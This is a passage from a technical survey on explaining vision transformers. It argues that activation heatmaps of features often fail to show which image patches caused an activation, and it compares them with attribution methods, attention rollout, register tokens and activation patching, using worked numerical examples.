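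Zhou and colleagues attributed each unit's activation to the input by removing parts of the input. Network Dissection dropped the removal step and used only the centre of each unit's receptive field to position the activation values when enlarging the map. A ViT has no such centre because its attention is global, so the values can only be positioned by the patch where each token started.

### Misleading crops in prototype networks

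Even in convolutional networks, an enlarged map can point to the wrong pixels. ProtoPNet, a classifier introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018), compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and shows the user the matching pairs as the reason for its decision. To display a part, it enlarges the grid of similarity scores and cuts out the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. *This Looks Like That* justifies this method on the grounds that a prototype's patch should be the one on which the prototype is most active.

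*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tested these crops in ProtoPNet and a similar model, ProtoTree, using photographs of birds and cars. It took the highest similarity score as the target and compared the enlarged maps with two backward methods. One averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other is LRP adapted to prototypes. In a deletion test, the backward methods were better at finding the pixels the score depended on. The test removed at most 2% of each image, which limits the problem of unnatural inputs.

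In one example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, the enlarged maps suggest that ProtoTree matched two images by their tree branches, although the birds also affected the score. A user could conclude that the model relies on the background. Much of this apparent bias disappeared when they used the backward methods instead. They also cite a study in which imprecise crops hid a real bias.

They blame the error on ignoring how much of the image each score depends on, which ProtoPNet's code computes but never uses. The 2014 measurements suggest how large the error can be. The top 5% of a 224 × 224 image would fill a square of about 50 × 50 pixels. That is less than half the area of the 72 × 72 region that drove a typical unit in that older, shallower network, so even a correctly placed crop can leave out most of the region that mattered.

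### SemanticLens

To describe a unit in SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images on which its average activation is highest and crop each one to the relevant part. They then pass the crops through a second model, such as CLIP, and average the resulting vectors. They found that 30 examples per unit were enough for a stable average. Labels and audits are based on these vectors, so both depend on how the images are cropped.

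For a convolutional network, the crop comes from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which starts from the unit's activation at the position where it is highest and passes this value back to the pixels. Dreyer and colleagues smooth the resulting heatmap with a wide blur and crop the image to include every pixel above 1% of the maximum. When they show examples to people, they also darken the pixels below 2%. They don't darken the crops they pass to the second model, because its training data might not have included such images.

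The 1% threshold is deliberately looser than ProtoPNet's top 5%. It removes only parts of the image with almost no relevance, so a crop is unlikely to lose the cause of an activation, though it may also include much that didn't cause it.

For vision transformers, they write in the preprint that "CRP is not applicable to ViT yet". They instead use the enlarged grid of token activations as the heatmap, citing Network Dissection as the inspiration. Crops made this way can therefore contain different things from crops made with CRP. If a bird feature is active over the sky because attention copied information from a beak, CRP would ideally highlight the beak, while the enlarged activations highlight the sky. A loose threshold might still include the beak in the crop, but only if the feature is also slightly active there or the beak happens to lie inside the rectangle.

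The statement about CRP is surprising because AttnLRP had appeared in 2024 and can take a unit's activation in a ViT as its target. The journal article came out in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* page. Dreyer and colleagues almost certainly knew about AttnLRP, since its lead author, Achtibat, was also the lead author on CRP, which Dreyer co-authored.

They don't explain the "yet", but their methods suggest a likely reason. They computed the heatmaps with the zennit-crp package and a set of LRP rules from the original CRP work on convolutional networks. AttnLRP needs different rules for attention and normalisation, a modified copy of each model, and a value of γ tuned for vision transformers. So there may have been no working CRP tool for ViTs, even though the necessary rules existed. If so, the sentence describes the state of their software and doesn't show that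 attributing a ViT unit to its input was impossible.

Members of the same group, including Achtibat and Dreyer, have since combined the two lines of work. *Concept-based explanation of gene expression prediction from H&E images* (Muench, Thielmann and colleagues, 2026) applies relevance propagation and concept discovery to transformer-based models that predict gene activity from stained tissue.

### Features of sparse autoencoders

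Work on vision SAEs relies on activation heatmaps even more, because an SAE gives every feature an activation at every patch. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced PatchSAE, a dictionary of 49,152 features for a CLIP model with the same 14 × 14 grid. They trained it on the output of the eleventh of twelve layers, so each token had already passed through eleven attention layers.

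To show where a feature is active, they multiply the pixels of each patch by the activation at its token. Patches with no activation turn black, and the rest stay visible in proportion to their activation. They describe the result as a soft segmentation mask. In one example, a feature for hens is active on the bird in two pictures of very different styles, while other features are active on a yellow colour or a net in only one of them.

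These pictures can fairly be called segmentation masks, since they mark where something is. But Lim and colleagues also call the method "spatial attribution" and write that the map highlights the "contributing patches". Neither term fits the definition of an attribution used here, because the researchers didn't measure what any patch contributed to the feature. They did remove features from the SAE's output, but to test a separate question, whether those features matter to classification.

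Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, use activation heatmaps in a more limited way. They rearrange a ViT's tokens into a grid, then search for a weighted sum of activation maps that reproduces a human-drawn outline of an object. A good match shows that the network stores information about the object at those positions. Activations are the right evidence for this, as they are in Network Dissection.

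Stevens and colleagues display features in the same way, with highlights that show activation strength. In their tool, a user marks patches of an image. The software adds up the SAE activations at those patches, picks the strongest features, and finds other images that activate them. The researchers treat a feature's apparent meaning as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature's value.

One of their comparisons shows why a highlight on a single picture is weak evidence. A CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and found a feature that was also active on the Brazilian pictures. The ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so anyone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would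 have mislabeled it.

This check improves the name of a feature, but neither it nor changing the feature's value identifies the patches that activated the feature.

Language-model researchers use a similar display, with words in place of patches. They collect passages that activate a feature strongly and colour each word piece by its activation. The picture has no interpolated values because there is no grid to enlarge. In a model that reads left to right, the cause must also lie at the highlighted word or before it. The highlight can still be easy to misread. If a feature for cold places is active at the last word of "The ice bear lives in the", readers will probably see that "the" isn't the reason, because the word has nothing to do with cold, but they have no such clue when the highlight is a bright patch of sky in an image.

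In the middle layers of a network, token position can be an especially poor guide to what an activation represents. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes how BERT's early layers build up information about the context while temporarily losing the token's identity, which the final layers reconstruct.

### Attention maps and rollout

People also use attention weights, another by-product of the forward pass, in place of attributions. In a ViT, one can take the class token's attention weights on the 196 patches in one head, arrange them in the same 14 × 14 grid, and enlarge the grid. ViT-Base produces 144 such maps, one for each head in each layer, so the user also has to choose among them or average them.

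A single attention map has the same weakness as an activation heatmap. If the class token attends to the sky in the last layer, the map is bright over the sky, regardless of what information the sky token holds by then. Attention rollout is meant to correct this by following the weights back through earlier layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* explains that the method assumes attention weights are the proportions in which tokens mix.

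In the earlier example, the sky token gave weight 0.7 to the beak, 0.2 to the wing and 0.1 to itself. If the class token then attends only to the sky, multiplying the weights credits the beak with 0.7, and the map correctly highlights the beak. But rollout also accounts for the residual connection by averaging each attention matrix with one in which every token attends only to itself. The sky token's weights become 0.35 for the beak, 0.1 for the wing and 0.55 for itself, so the sky again gets the most credit. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, since the real balance depends on the sizes and directions of the vectors.

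Unlike an activation heatmap, rollout follows information between tokens, but it can't distinguish one feature from another. At a given layer, a bird feature and a feature for the colour blue would get the same rollout map from the same sky token.

The best-known argument about attention as explanation began in 2019, before most of these tools existed. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in text models often correlated weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They also found very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, and argued that the original weights therefore couldn't be *the* explanation of it.

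Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example, while a real model has to produce its weights from the input. They trained complete models to keep the original predictions while using different attention weights. A simpler model guided by these new weights did worse than one guided by the original weights, so the original weights contained something useful about the task. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only possible one.

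*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), which defends attention, points out that both sides worked mainly with recurrent networks that had a single attention layer on top. It argues that in a full transformer the attention layers prepare the input for the feed-forward layers, so they should have a causal effect on the output. This is surely right, but it doesn't make an attention weight a measure of importance. In the example, the wing had a weight of 0.2, and deleting it raised the output.

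The dispute over attention weights doesn't directly apply to feature heatmaps, which use activations instead. But it established a useful standard that researchers should test a quantity from the forward pass against changes to the input before treating it as a measure of importance. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that attention maps are still widely used for debugging. Activation heatmaps have received much less of this scrutiny.

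### The case for activation heatmaps

Activation heatmaps need no propagation rules or baseline, so users don't have to choose between CP-LRP and AttnLRP or tune γ. They also work for any model whose tokens have a position in the input.

Activation heatmaps are also fast to compute, but this is usually a minor advantage. To attribute 30 example images for each of PatchSAE's 49,152 features, AttnLRP would need one backward pass for each pair of feature and image, or about 1.5 million in total. Finding those images already requires running the whole dataset through the model, and ImageNet has 1.2 million training images. Attribution would therefore multiply the compute by a small factor, which a research group could usually manage for a dictionary it builds once.

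Speed matters more in an interactive tool, where a user uploads a picture and browses through features. One forward pass produces the maps for all 49,152 features. Leave-one-out is more practical here because each run with a patch removed gives the new activation of every feature, so the same 196 extra runs cover them all. The user still has to wait for those runs.

Activation heatmaps are also attractive because they often look right. Features for hens are active on hens, and raters accepted most of Network Dissection's labels in the last layer. In a ViT too, there are good reasons to expect some overlap between the patches where a feature is active and the patches that caused the activation. The residual connection keeps each patch's own content in its token's vector, and the neighbouring patches that attention draws information from often belong to the same object.

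However, a heatmap that looks right may not be faithful. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) distinguishes accurate concept maps, which match the region people have marked, from faithful ones, which identify what drives the model's response. For example, if attention spread information about a hen's comb across the bird, a hen feature could be active on every patch of the hen because of the comb alone. Its heatmap would match the hen's outline almost perfectly, even though covering the tail would make no difference to the feature.

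## Where a feature fires and what made it fire

In the hen example, the comb that made the feature fire was at least inside the bright region. But a single attention head can make a feature brightest over a patch whose content had no effect on the feature.

### Two tokens and one attention head

Suppose token A covers a bird's beak and token B covers some sky. One entry of each token's vector records beak content, with a value of 1 at A and 0 at B. An attention head reads this entry and writes what it finds into a second entry, which starts at 0 for both tokens. Token A gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to B. Token B gives weight 0.9 to A and 0.1 to itself. After the layer, the second entry is

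$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2 \ \text{ at A}, \qquad 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9 \ \text{ at B}.$$

A "bird" feature that reads the second entry therefore has activation 0.2 over the beak and 0.9 over the sky. Its heatmap is 4.5 times as bright over the sky as over the beak.

To find the cause, we can blank the content of one patch at a time while holding the attention weights fixed:

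| Content removed | Feature at A | Feature at B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Beak (A) | 0 | 0 |
| Sky (B) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Only the beak makes any difference, even to the activation over the sky.

The example works because the head writes in a different direction from the one it reads. If it wrote back into the first entry, and the feature read that entry, the residual connection would keep the original 1 at the beak. The activations would then be 1.2 at A and 0.9 at B, and the heatmap would be brightest in the right place. But a head's learned maps can change the direction, so a feature can respond to just the content that attention has moved.

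Holding the attention weights fixed also ignores one way the sky could matter, since token B's query helped determine that B attended to the beak. Suppose that blanking the sky made B attend equally to both tokens. The feature at B would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, giving the sky a LOO score of 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the beak. The sky would then be a real cause of the feature's value, but only through its effect on the attention weights, not on the information the head reads from the beak. CP-LRP would give the beak 0.9. AttnLRP would give the beak about 0.50 and the sky about 0.05, if B's attention scores before the softmax were 2.2 for the beak and 0 for the sky. All three methods rank the beak first, while the heatmap ranks the sky first.

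### How much of a token comes from its own position

How far real models resemble this example depends on how much content attention moves. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT-Base, a text model with twelve layers. They calculated how sensitive the vector $e_j^{\ell}$ at position $j$ and layer $\ell$ is to each input token $x_i$, and expressed this as a share of the total:

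$$c_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\ell} / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\ell} / \partial x_k \rVert_2}.$$

They used 408 examples from a dataset of paraphrases, with an average length of 58 tokens. The share that comes from a token's own input falls with depth:

| After layer | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens for which another input has a larger share |
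|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, almost nine tenths of the influence on a typical vector in the last layer comes from other positions.

The measure is itself based on gradients, so it barely registers influence that passes through a saturated softmax. It also adds up the sizes of the gradients, so many weak influences can together outweigh a strong one. If a token's own input had a gradient of size 1 and each of 57 others had one of 0.15, its own share would be only about 10%. An equal split among 58 tokens would give each one 1.7%, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share.

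Brunner and colleagues also found that a token's identity mostly survives to the last layer. They trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input embeddings, then looked for the closest input token in the same sentence, which was the right one 93% of the time. It can therefore be possible to identify a token from its vector even when the vector also contains a lot of information from other tokens.

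Neither result shows what caused a particular feature to fire, because a feature depends on only one direction of the vector. In the two-token example, the bird feature at B depends entirely on the beak's content, even if most of B's vector still represents the sky.

In BERT, the borrowed content came mostly from nearby words, although distant words contributed more in later layers. If vision transformers behaved the same way, most features would activate only a patch or two away from their cause, and heatmaps would be slightly blurred. Some background patches don't fit this pattern.

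### Background patches that hold information about the whole image

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several vision transformers, often on plain background. The tokens at these spots had output vectors about ten times as long as those of other tokens, so researchers call them high-norm tokens. In the largest version of DINOv2, they made up 2.37% of patch tokens and began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours.

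To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. For the image classification tasks, they picked one high-norm or one ordinary patch token at random from each image:

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
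| Species of bird | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The high-norm tokens contain less information about their own position and much more about the subject of the image. A bird's species can't be identified from a patch of plain background alone, so attention must have brought that information from other tokens. An SAE feature is also a linear readout, followed by a ReLU, so a feature for a species could activate strongly on such a token, though these results don't show that any trained SAE has such a feature.

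Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. They gave the models separate space for this by adding a few tokens, called registers, to the input sequence. When they retrained three kinds of vision transformer with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. The resulting heatmaps are cleaner, but they omit any feature activation on a register because registers, like the class token, have no place in the image grid.

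High-norm tokens don't appear in every model. Darcet and colleagues found them in only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, and found none in DINOv2's predecessor, DINO. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, had them even in its Base size.

### Moving the stored information

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that they could change where a high-norm token appears without changing the image. In OpenCLIP, they traced these tokens to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward layers. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero at all other tokens. The high norm then appeared at the chosen token, and the class token's attention in the last layer shifted to that token. They also arranged high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

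They also moved the high norm to an extra token outside the image. In a Large DINOv2 model, a linear classifier trained on this token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as one trained on the original high-norm tokens. A classifier trained on a token from the centre of the image reached 73.3%. The extra token covered no part of the image, so this information can't have come from an image patch at its own position.

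Without such edits, high-norm tokens tend to appear on uniform patches. The sky's uniformity may therefore help explain why the model stored information there, but that information came from other parts of the image. Similarly, in the two-token example, the sky's query could affect where the head attended.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that attention sinks, tokens that receive an unusually large share of attention, don't always pass on information. Some sinks have values close to zero, and replacing such a value with one from another image hardly changed the patch vectors in the final layer. Other sinks broadcast the same content to many tokens, and removing their values changed the final vectors substantially. In a model with registers, both kinds of sink also occurred among the registers. A bright spot on an attention map could therefore mark a token that stores information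 or one that receives attention when a head has no information to add.

### Similar to the class token, but unnecessary

Content also appears in the wrong place in models without high-norm tokens. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared each patch's final vector with the class token's and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside a box drawn around the object. For convolutional networks, which have no class token, it used the average over all positions instead.

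| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images without labels (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| Images paired with text (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

The figures measure how often the most similar patch was inside the box. The vision transformers did worse than the convolutional networks with every training method, including DINO, which has no high-norm tokens. Adding registers did not improve the results.

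Shi and colleagues covered parts of the input images of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Covering more than half the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not lower accuracy. When they started with the least similar patches instead, accuracy fell by up to 60% once they had covered 70% of the image. A map of similarity to the class token would therefore mostly highlight patches that the model does not need to classify the image.

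Other patches could have made up for the covered ones, but redundancy alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy both held up when most of the highlighted patches were covered and fell so far in the reverse test.

Shi and colleagues blame what they call lazy aggregation. Image labels don't specify where the object is, and global attention lets the model spread information about the object into the many background tokens. To test attention's role, they limited it to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small. The share of images with the most similar patch inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. This supports their explanation, though the restricted model also classified images less accurately (63.9%, down from 72.3%).

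Their masking results suggest that the model usually doesn't need the background pixels, but uses the background tokens to hold information about the object. They describe the background patches as shortcuts, which could be misread as saying that the model recognises objects by their surroundings.

### A conflicting result about high-norm tokens

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, reached a different conclusion from Darcet and colleagues. They trained SAEs on the tokens with the highest norms at layer 8 of DINOv2-Small and found features that seemed to represent texture and background. When they set the five most active of these features to zero, the cosine similarity between the final patch vectors and the originals dropped by only 0.31%.

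However, Darcet and colleagues had found no high-norm outliers in DINOv2 models this small. Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, which always yields some tokens, even if none is unusual. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) similarly takes the top 2% in each model it compares. The features that Varma and colleagues found may therefore come from fairly ordinary tokens, in which case we would expect texture and background.

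Their labels also depend on the assumption we are trying to test. A vision-language model captioned the image patches where each feature was most active. If a token over the sky held information about a bird, that model would have received only the patch of sky. Varma and colleagues checked the labels by projecting the activations into CLIP's representation space, and the results agreed. This makes the labels more credible, but it doesn't identify which parts of the image produced the activations.

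### Tracing features back to their causes

The work on registers shows that information can end up far from its source, but it doesn't trace individual features back to the patches that caused them. Han and colleagues do this with a method they call Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). The patches' attribution scores for one feature's activation make up the feature's effective receptive field (ERF) on that image:

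$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\, A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\},$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $I$ and $A$ is the attribution of patch $p$. This differs from the fixed receptive field of a convolutional unit, because it can change from one image to the next and may include patches anywhere.

Han and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model on 500 million ImageNet patches. Their main attribution method is AttnLRP, which passes the activation back through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer to the patches. They also tried integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

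Han and colleagues named one feature "Despair". In one image, it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but its ERF highlighted spilled pills elsewhere. They write that this feature responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature appeared to respond to an open mouth, but its ERF also included the eyes and nose, so they interpreted it as responding to a roaring face.

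In insertion tests that began with a blank image, adding patches in ERF order restored the feature's activation much faster than adding them in order of activation, across layers. ERF order also did slightly better for features active in the same place as their cause. AttnLRP worked best among the attribution methods.

They then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and called a feature non-local if the patches where it was most active didn't match its ERF. Non-local features were rare before layer 9, and the early ones were all active only at the class token. They became much more common in later layers, reaching about 14% at layer 22 of 24. Many of these represented abstract or composite ideas, such as "knight in armour" and "three".

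### How much the 14% figure means

For about 86% of the features inspected at layer 22, the heatmap pointed to roughly the right place. This figure and BERT's 10.7% measure different things. The BERT measure counts every small influence on a whole vector, while Han and colleagues looked for visible mismatches in individual features. A feature can therefore pass their inspection even if its heatmap leaves out part of the cause, as with the eyes and nose of the roaring face.

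The sample is also small. If the 100 features were a random sample, 14 non-local ones would be consistent with a true share between about 9% and 22%. But Han and colleagues took the first 100 features in each dictionary, and the dictionaries were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail. In some versions of this design, the first features have to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so they tend to be more general. The share of non-local features could therefore be higher or lower among the other features. They acknowledge that judging features by hand is subjective and that larger studies will need automated criteria.

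Each judgement also depends on AttnLRP, whose rules for attention are disputed. If those rules assign relevance to the wrong patch, a feature could look non-local when it is active where its cause lies, or look local when its cause lies elsewhere.

The insertion test provides some independent support because it runs the model on changed images. However, unnatural inputs and pathway rerouting can distort it, as they distort tests of class scores.

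Blanking the image also changes the token where the feature was active. Suppose again that a blank sky token attends equally to both patches in the two-token example. If we restore the beak first, the feature over the sky rises from 0 to 0.5, then reaches 0.9 when we restore the sky. If we restore the sky first, the feature stays at 0. The test correctly ranks the beak above the sky but understates the beak's effect in the full image.

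Ranking patches by activation is also a weak baseline. If the most active patch is on the floor, almost any order that starts with the main objects may do better. The test is therefore good evidence that activation is a poor guide to causes, but weaker evidence that the ERF ranks the causes correctly.

Testing the claim that "Despair" needs both the pills and the face requires a different experiment, because scores for single patches can't distinguish AND from OR. One could run the model three more times, covering only the pills, only the face, and both, and record the feature's activation at the same token each time. If the feature needs both objects, covering either one should switch it off.

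High-norm tokens might explain some of the non-local features. Han and colleagues used an OpenCLIP model, and Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP models of the same size. These tokens appear in background patches like the one in the "Despair" example. Han and colleagues don't report token norms, so this explanation is a guess.

### Named concepts on vision transformers

Two methods published in 2026 are meant to show where named concepts, such as "yellow beak", appear in an image. Both work on convolutional networks but have problems on vision transformers.

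In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for 25 short descriptions of each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP estimates how well each description matches each region of the training images. The method then learns one direction in the classifier's activation space for each description, so that the directions, weighted by CLIP's scores, reconstruct the activations. For a new image, it calculates how much of each direction is present at every position and displays the result as a heatmap. The heatmap therefore shows where the network represents a concept, like an activation heatmap for an SAE feature.

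For convolutional networks trained on everyday images, these maps usually highlighted the named part. Akash and colleagues then applied the method to the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16, just before its last block. The map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile, and the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. The maps still highlighted the right place for some concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana.

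They also measured how much the classifier's performance fell when they removed the most important concepts. A higher score means that the concepts mattered more. The ViT scored 0.02 and a ResNet-34 scored 0.90. But this gap is little evidence of where the concepts are, because the class token kept its original vector, which had already collected information from the patches. Removing concepts from the patch tokens could therefore affect the prediction only through the last block. Akash and colleagues warn that the two scores aren't comparable for this reason. Adding the most important concepts gave the ViT a score of 0.98, but the unchanged class token may explain that result too.

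The maps are better evidence, although the published examples cover only four classes. Some descriptions, such as "cold blooded", don't correspond to any visible part, so it's unclear where a correct map should be bright. A convolutional network had a similar problem with photographs of skin lesions. Most of its concepts appeared on the border of the lesion or the surrounding skin rather than the interior, the most important area for diagnosis. Attention probably contributed to the diffuse maps on the ViT, but the method can also put concepts in the wrong place.

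*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by producing local concept maps only for convolutional networks. It multiplies a map of where a concept is present by a map of relevance to the prediction, so a position needs a high value in both. Both maps use the grid of an internal layer. On a transformer, the same method could make the error in the two-token example worse. If later layers used the bird feature at the sky token, both maps would be strongest over the sky, and so would their product.

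For vision transformers, ConEx only estimates how important each concept is to a class across the whole dataset. Elisha and colleagues call local concept maps an open challenge. They argue that patch tokens don't stay reliably linked to their positions, and that patches of 16 × 16 pixels are too coarse for small parts such as beaks. They also write that current methods can't produce separate maps for two concepts in neighbouring patches, such as a yellow beak and a black eye.

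Elisha and colleagues' own measurements give a more moderate picture of patch tokens. To represent a concept in a ViT, they average the layer-6 vectors of the patches that cover it, which worked better than using the class token. The patch tokens must therefore still contain useful information about their own part of the image halfway through the network. The resulting concept directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with new examples in ViT-Base, compared with 0.68 in ResNet-50. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the difficulty of working with patches, though cosine similarities from different networks aren't directly comparable.

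The claim that no current method can separate neighbouring concepts seems too strong. CaFE produces a separate attribution map for every SAE feature, so features for a beak and an eye would each get their own. It's harder to show that those maps are correct. Elisha and colleagues say the field still needs a test of spatial accuracy for individual concepts, and inspecting 100 features by hand doesn't provide one.

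## How strongly a feature fires and how much it matters to the prediction

Suppose an attribution method traces a bird feature that fires over the sky back to the beak. We then know what made the feature fire, but not whether the feature affected the prediction. The brightness of an activation heatmap is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the prediction too.

Suppose two features feed directly into a class score. The first has an activation of 10 and an output weight of 0.01, so it contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The second has an activation of 1 and an output weight of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. The first feature is ten times as bright on a heatmap, but the second adds five times as much to the score.

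Those weights are for one class. For another class they might be −0.3 and 0.2, so the first feature, with an activation of 10, would lower the score by 3, and the second, with an activation of 1, would raise it by 0.2. The activations don't depend on the class, so an SAE's activation heatmaps look the same whichever class the user asks about. If the SAE uses a ReLU, its heatmaps also can't mark evidence against a class, because its activations are never negative.

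The size of an activation is partly a convention. If we double a feature's activation and halve the length of its decoder direction, the SAE rebuilds the same vector. Fixing the length of every direction at one removes this ambiguity, and activations then measure how much each feature adds to the token's vector. But the later layers may hardly use the direction in which a feature adds to the vector.

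### Activation patching and activation times gradient

In a real network a feature has no fixed output weight, because the layers after it are non-linear. Activation patching measures its effect directly. The experimenter runs the model on an input, replaces one internal activation $a_j$ with a reference value, computes the remaining layers again, and records how far the output $y$ changes:

$$E_j = y(a_j) - y(a_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

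The reference can be zero or the feature's activation on a second input, such as the same photograph without the bird. Setting the feature to zero is leave-one-out applied to a feature instead of a patch. Each feature needs its own run, so if an SAE keeps 64 features active at each of the 197 tokens in a ViT-Base, one image has 12,608 activations to test separately.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from the slope of the output:

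$$E_j \approx (a_j - a_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

With a reference of zero, the estimate is the feature's activation times its gradient. This is the gradient-times-input method applied inside the network. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every feature. In the two-feature example, the estimates are 0.1 and 0.5, which are exact because the output is linear.

Like gradient times input, the estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the current activation and the reference. Suppose a feature with activation 10 is the only input to a sigmoid, which turns it into a probability of 0.99995. The slope there is about 0.000045, so the estimated effect is 0.00045, but setting the feature to zero would lower the probability to 0.5. Using the score before the sigmoid as the target avoids this error.

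A threshold inside the network can cause the opposite error, making the estimate too large. If the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 9)$ and $a$ is 10, the estimate is 10, but removing the feature lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0.

Patching one feature at a time, like leave-one-out on patches, misses features that can substitute for each other, even when every measurement is exact. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of $n$ components would require intervening on every subset, or $2^n$ runs.

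### Features of CLIP's class token

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared activation with these measures of effect on CLIP. They trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the class token's vector after the last transformer block, keeping the 64 largest activations and setting the rest to zero. CLIP scores an image against a text by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Only a normalisation and a linear projection separate the class token's vector from the image's final one, so the effects of features are unusually easy to calculate.

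The logit lens is a popular shortcut for relating a feature to an output. It sends the feature's direction through the final steps by itself and compares the resulting vector $p_j$ with the text's vector $t$, using $\cos(p_j, t)$ as the score. This score depends on the text but not on the image, so a feature gets the same score whether it is strong in the image or absent.

Dreyer and colleagues derive the connection between this score and activation times gradient. Let $e$ be the image's final vector and $y = \cos(e, t)$ the model's output. If the learned shift in the normalisation is small enough to ignore,

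$$a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = a_j\, c_j \big[\cos(p_j, t) - y \cos(p_j, e)\big].$$

The factor $c_j$ is positive and depends on how long the feature's vectors are relative to the whole image's. The activation only scales the result. The bracketed term determines whether the feature raises or lowers the output, and for which texts.

The second term in the bracket is needed because cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose the image has similarity 0.3 with the text. One feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the text and 0.9 with the image, so its bracket is 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.07. Another has cosines of 0.15 and 0.1, so its bracket is 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12. The first feature points almost the same way as the image's vector, so it mostly makes the vector longer and turns it slightly away from the text. The second points in a mostly different direction and turns the vector toward the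 text. The logit lens ranks the first feature higher because it uses only the cosine with the text.

The formula also shows a weakness of the gradient estimate. If one feature made up the whole image vector, its cosine with the image would be 1 and its cosine with the text would be $y$, so the bracket would be zero. Changing the feature's strength slightly wouldn't change the similarity, but deleting the feature would leave no vector to compare. Normalisation causes this problem, as it did for patches.

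To compare the scores, Dreyer and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on features instead of pixels. They used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, and the class names as texts. In one deletion test, they set each image's ten highest-scoring features to zero, one after another, and recorded the similarity at each step. In another, they averaged the scores over each class and deleted features in the same order for all its images. The insertion test began with every feature at zero and restored them in order of score.

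One of the baselines, called Energy, is a feature's activation multiplied by the length of its direction. The SAEs fix that length at one, so Energy is just the activation. On the two deletion tests, ranking by activation gave areas between 19 and 22, where lower is better. A random order of the active features gave areas between 25 and 26, and integrated gradients gave about 17 to 18. Activation is therefore a fairly useful ranking, since it achieved roughly half or more of the improvement over random order that integrated gradients did.

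Dreyer and colleagues ranked activation times gradient first for both deletion and insertion, but its lead is less clear in their wider comparison of four CLIP models. Multiplying the activation by the logit lens score worked about as well for deletion but often did worse for insertion, where the correction term matters more. Integrated gradients generally did best when many features were deleted, but took about ten times as much compute. Dreyer and colleagues did not test exact patching, which would have taken little compute because so little of the model runs after the SAE. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy the gradient estimate loses.

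In the two largest models, the most active feature often did not behave as its activation would suggest. Dreyer and colleagues infer that a highly active feature can contribute nothing to the output and may even work against it.

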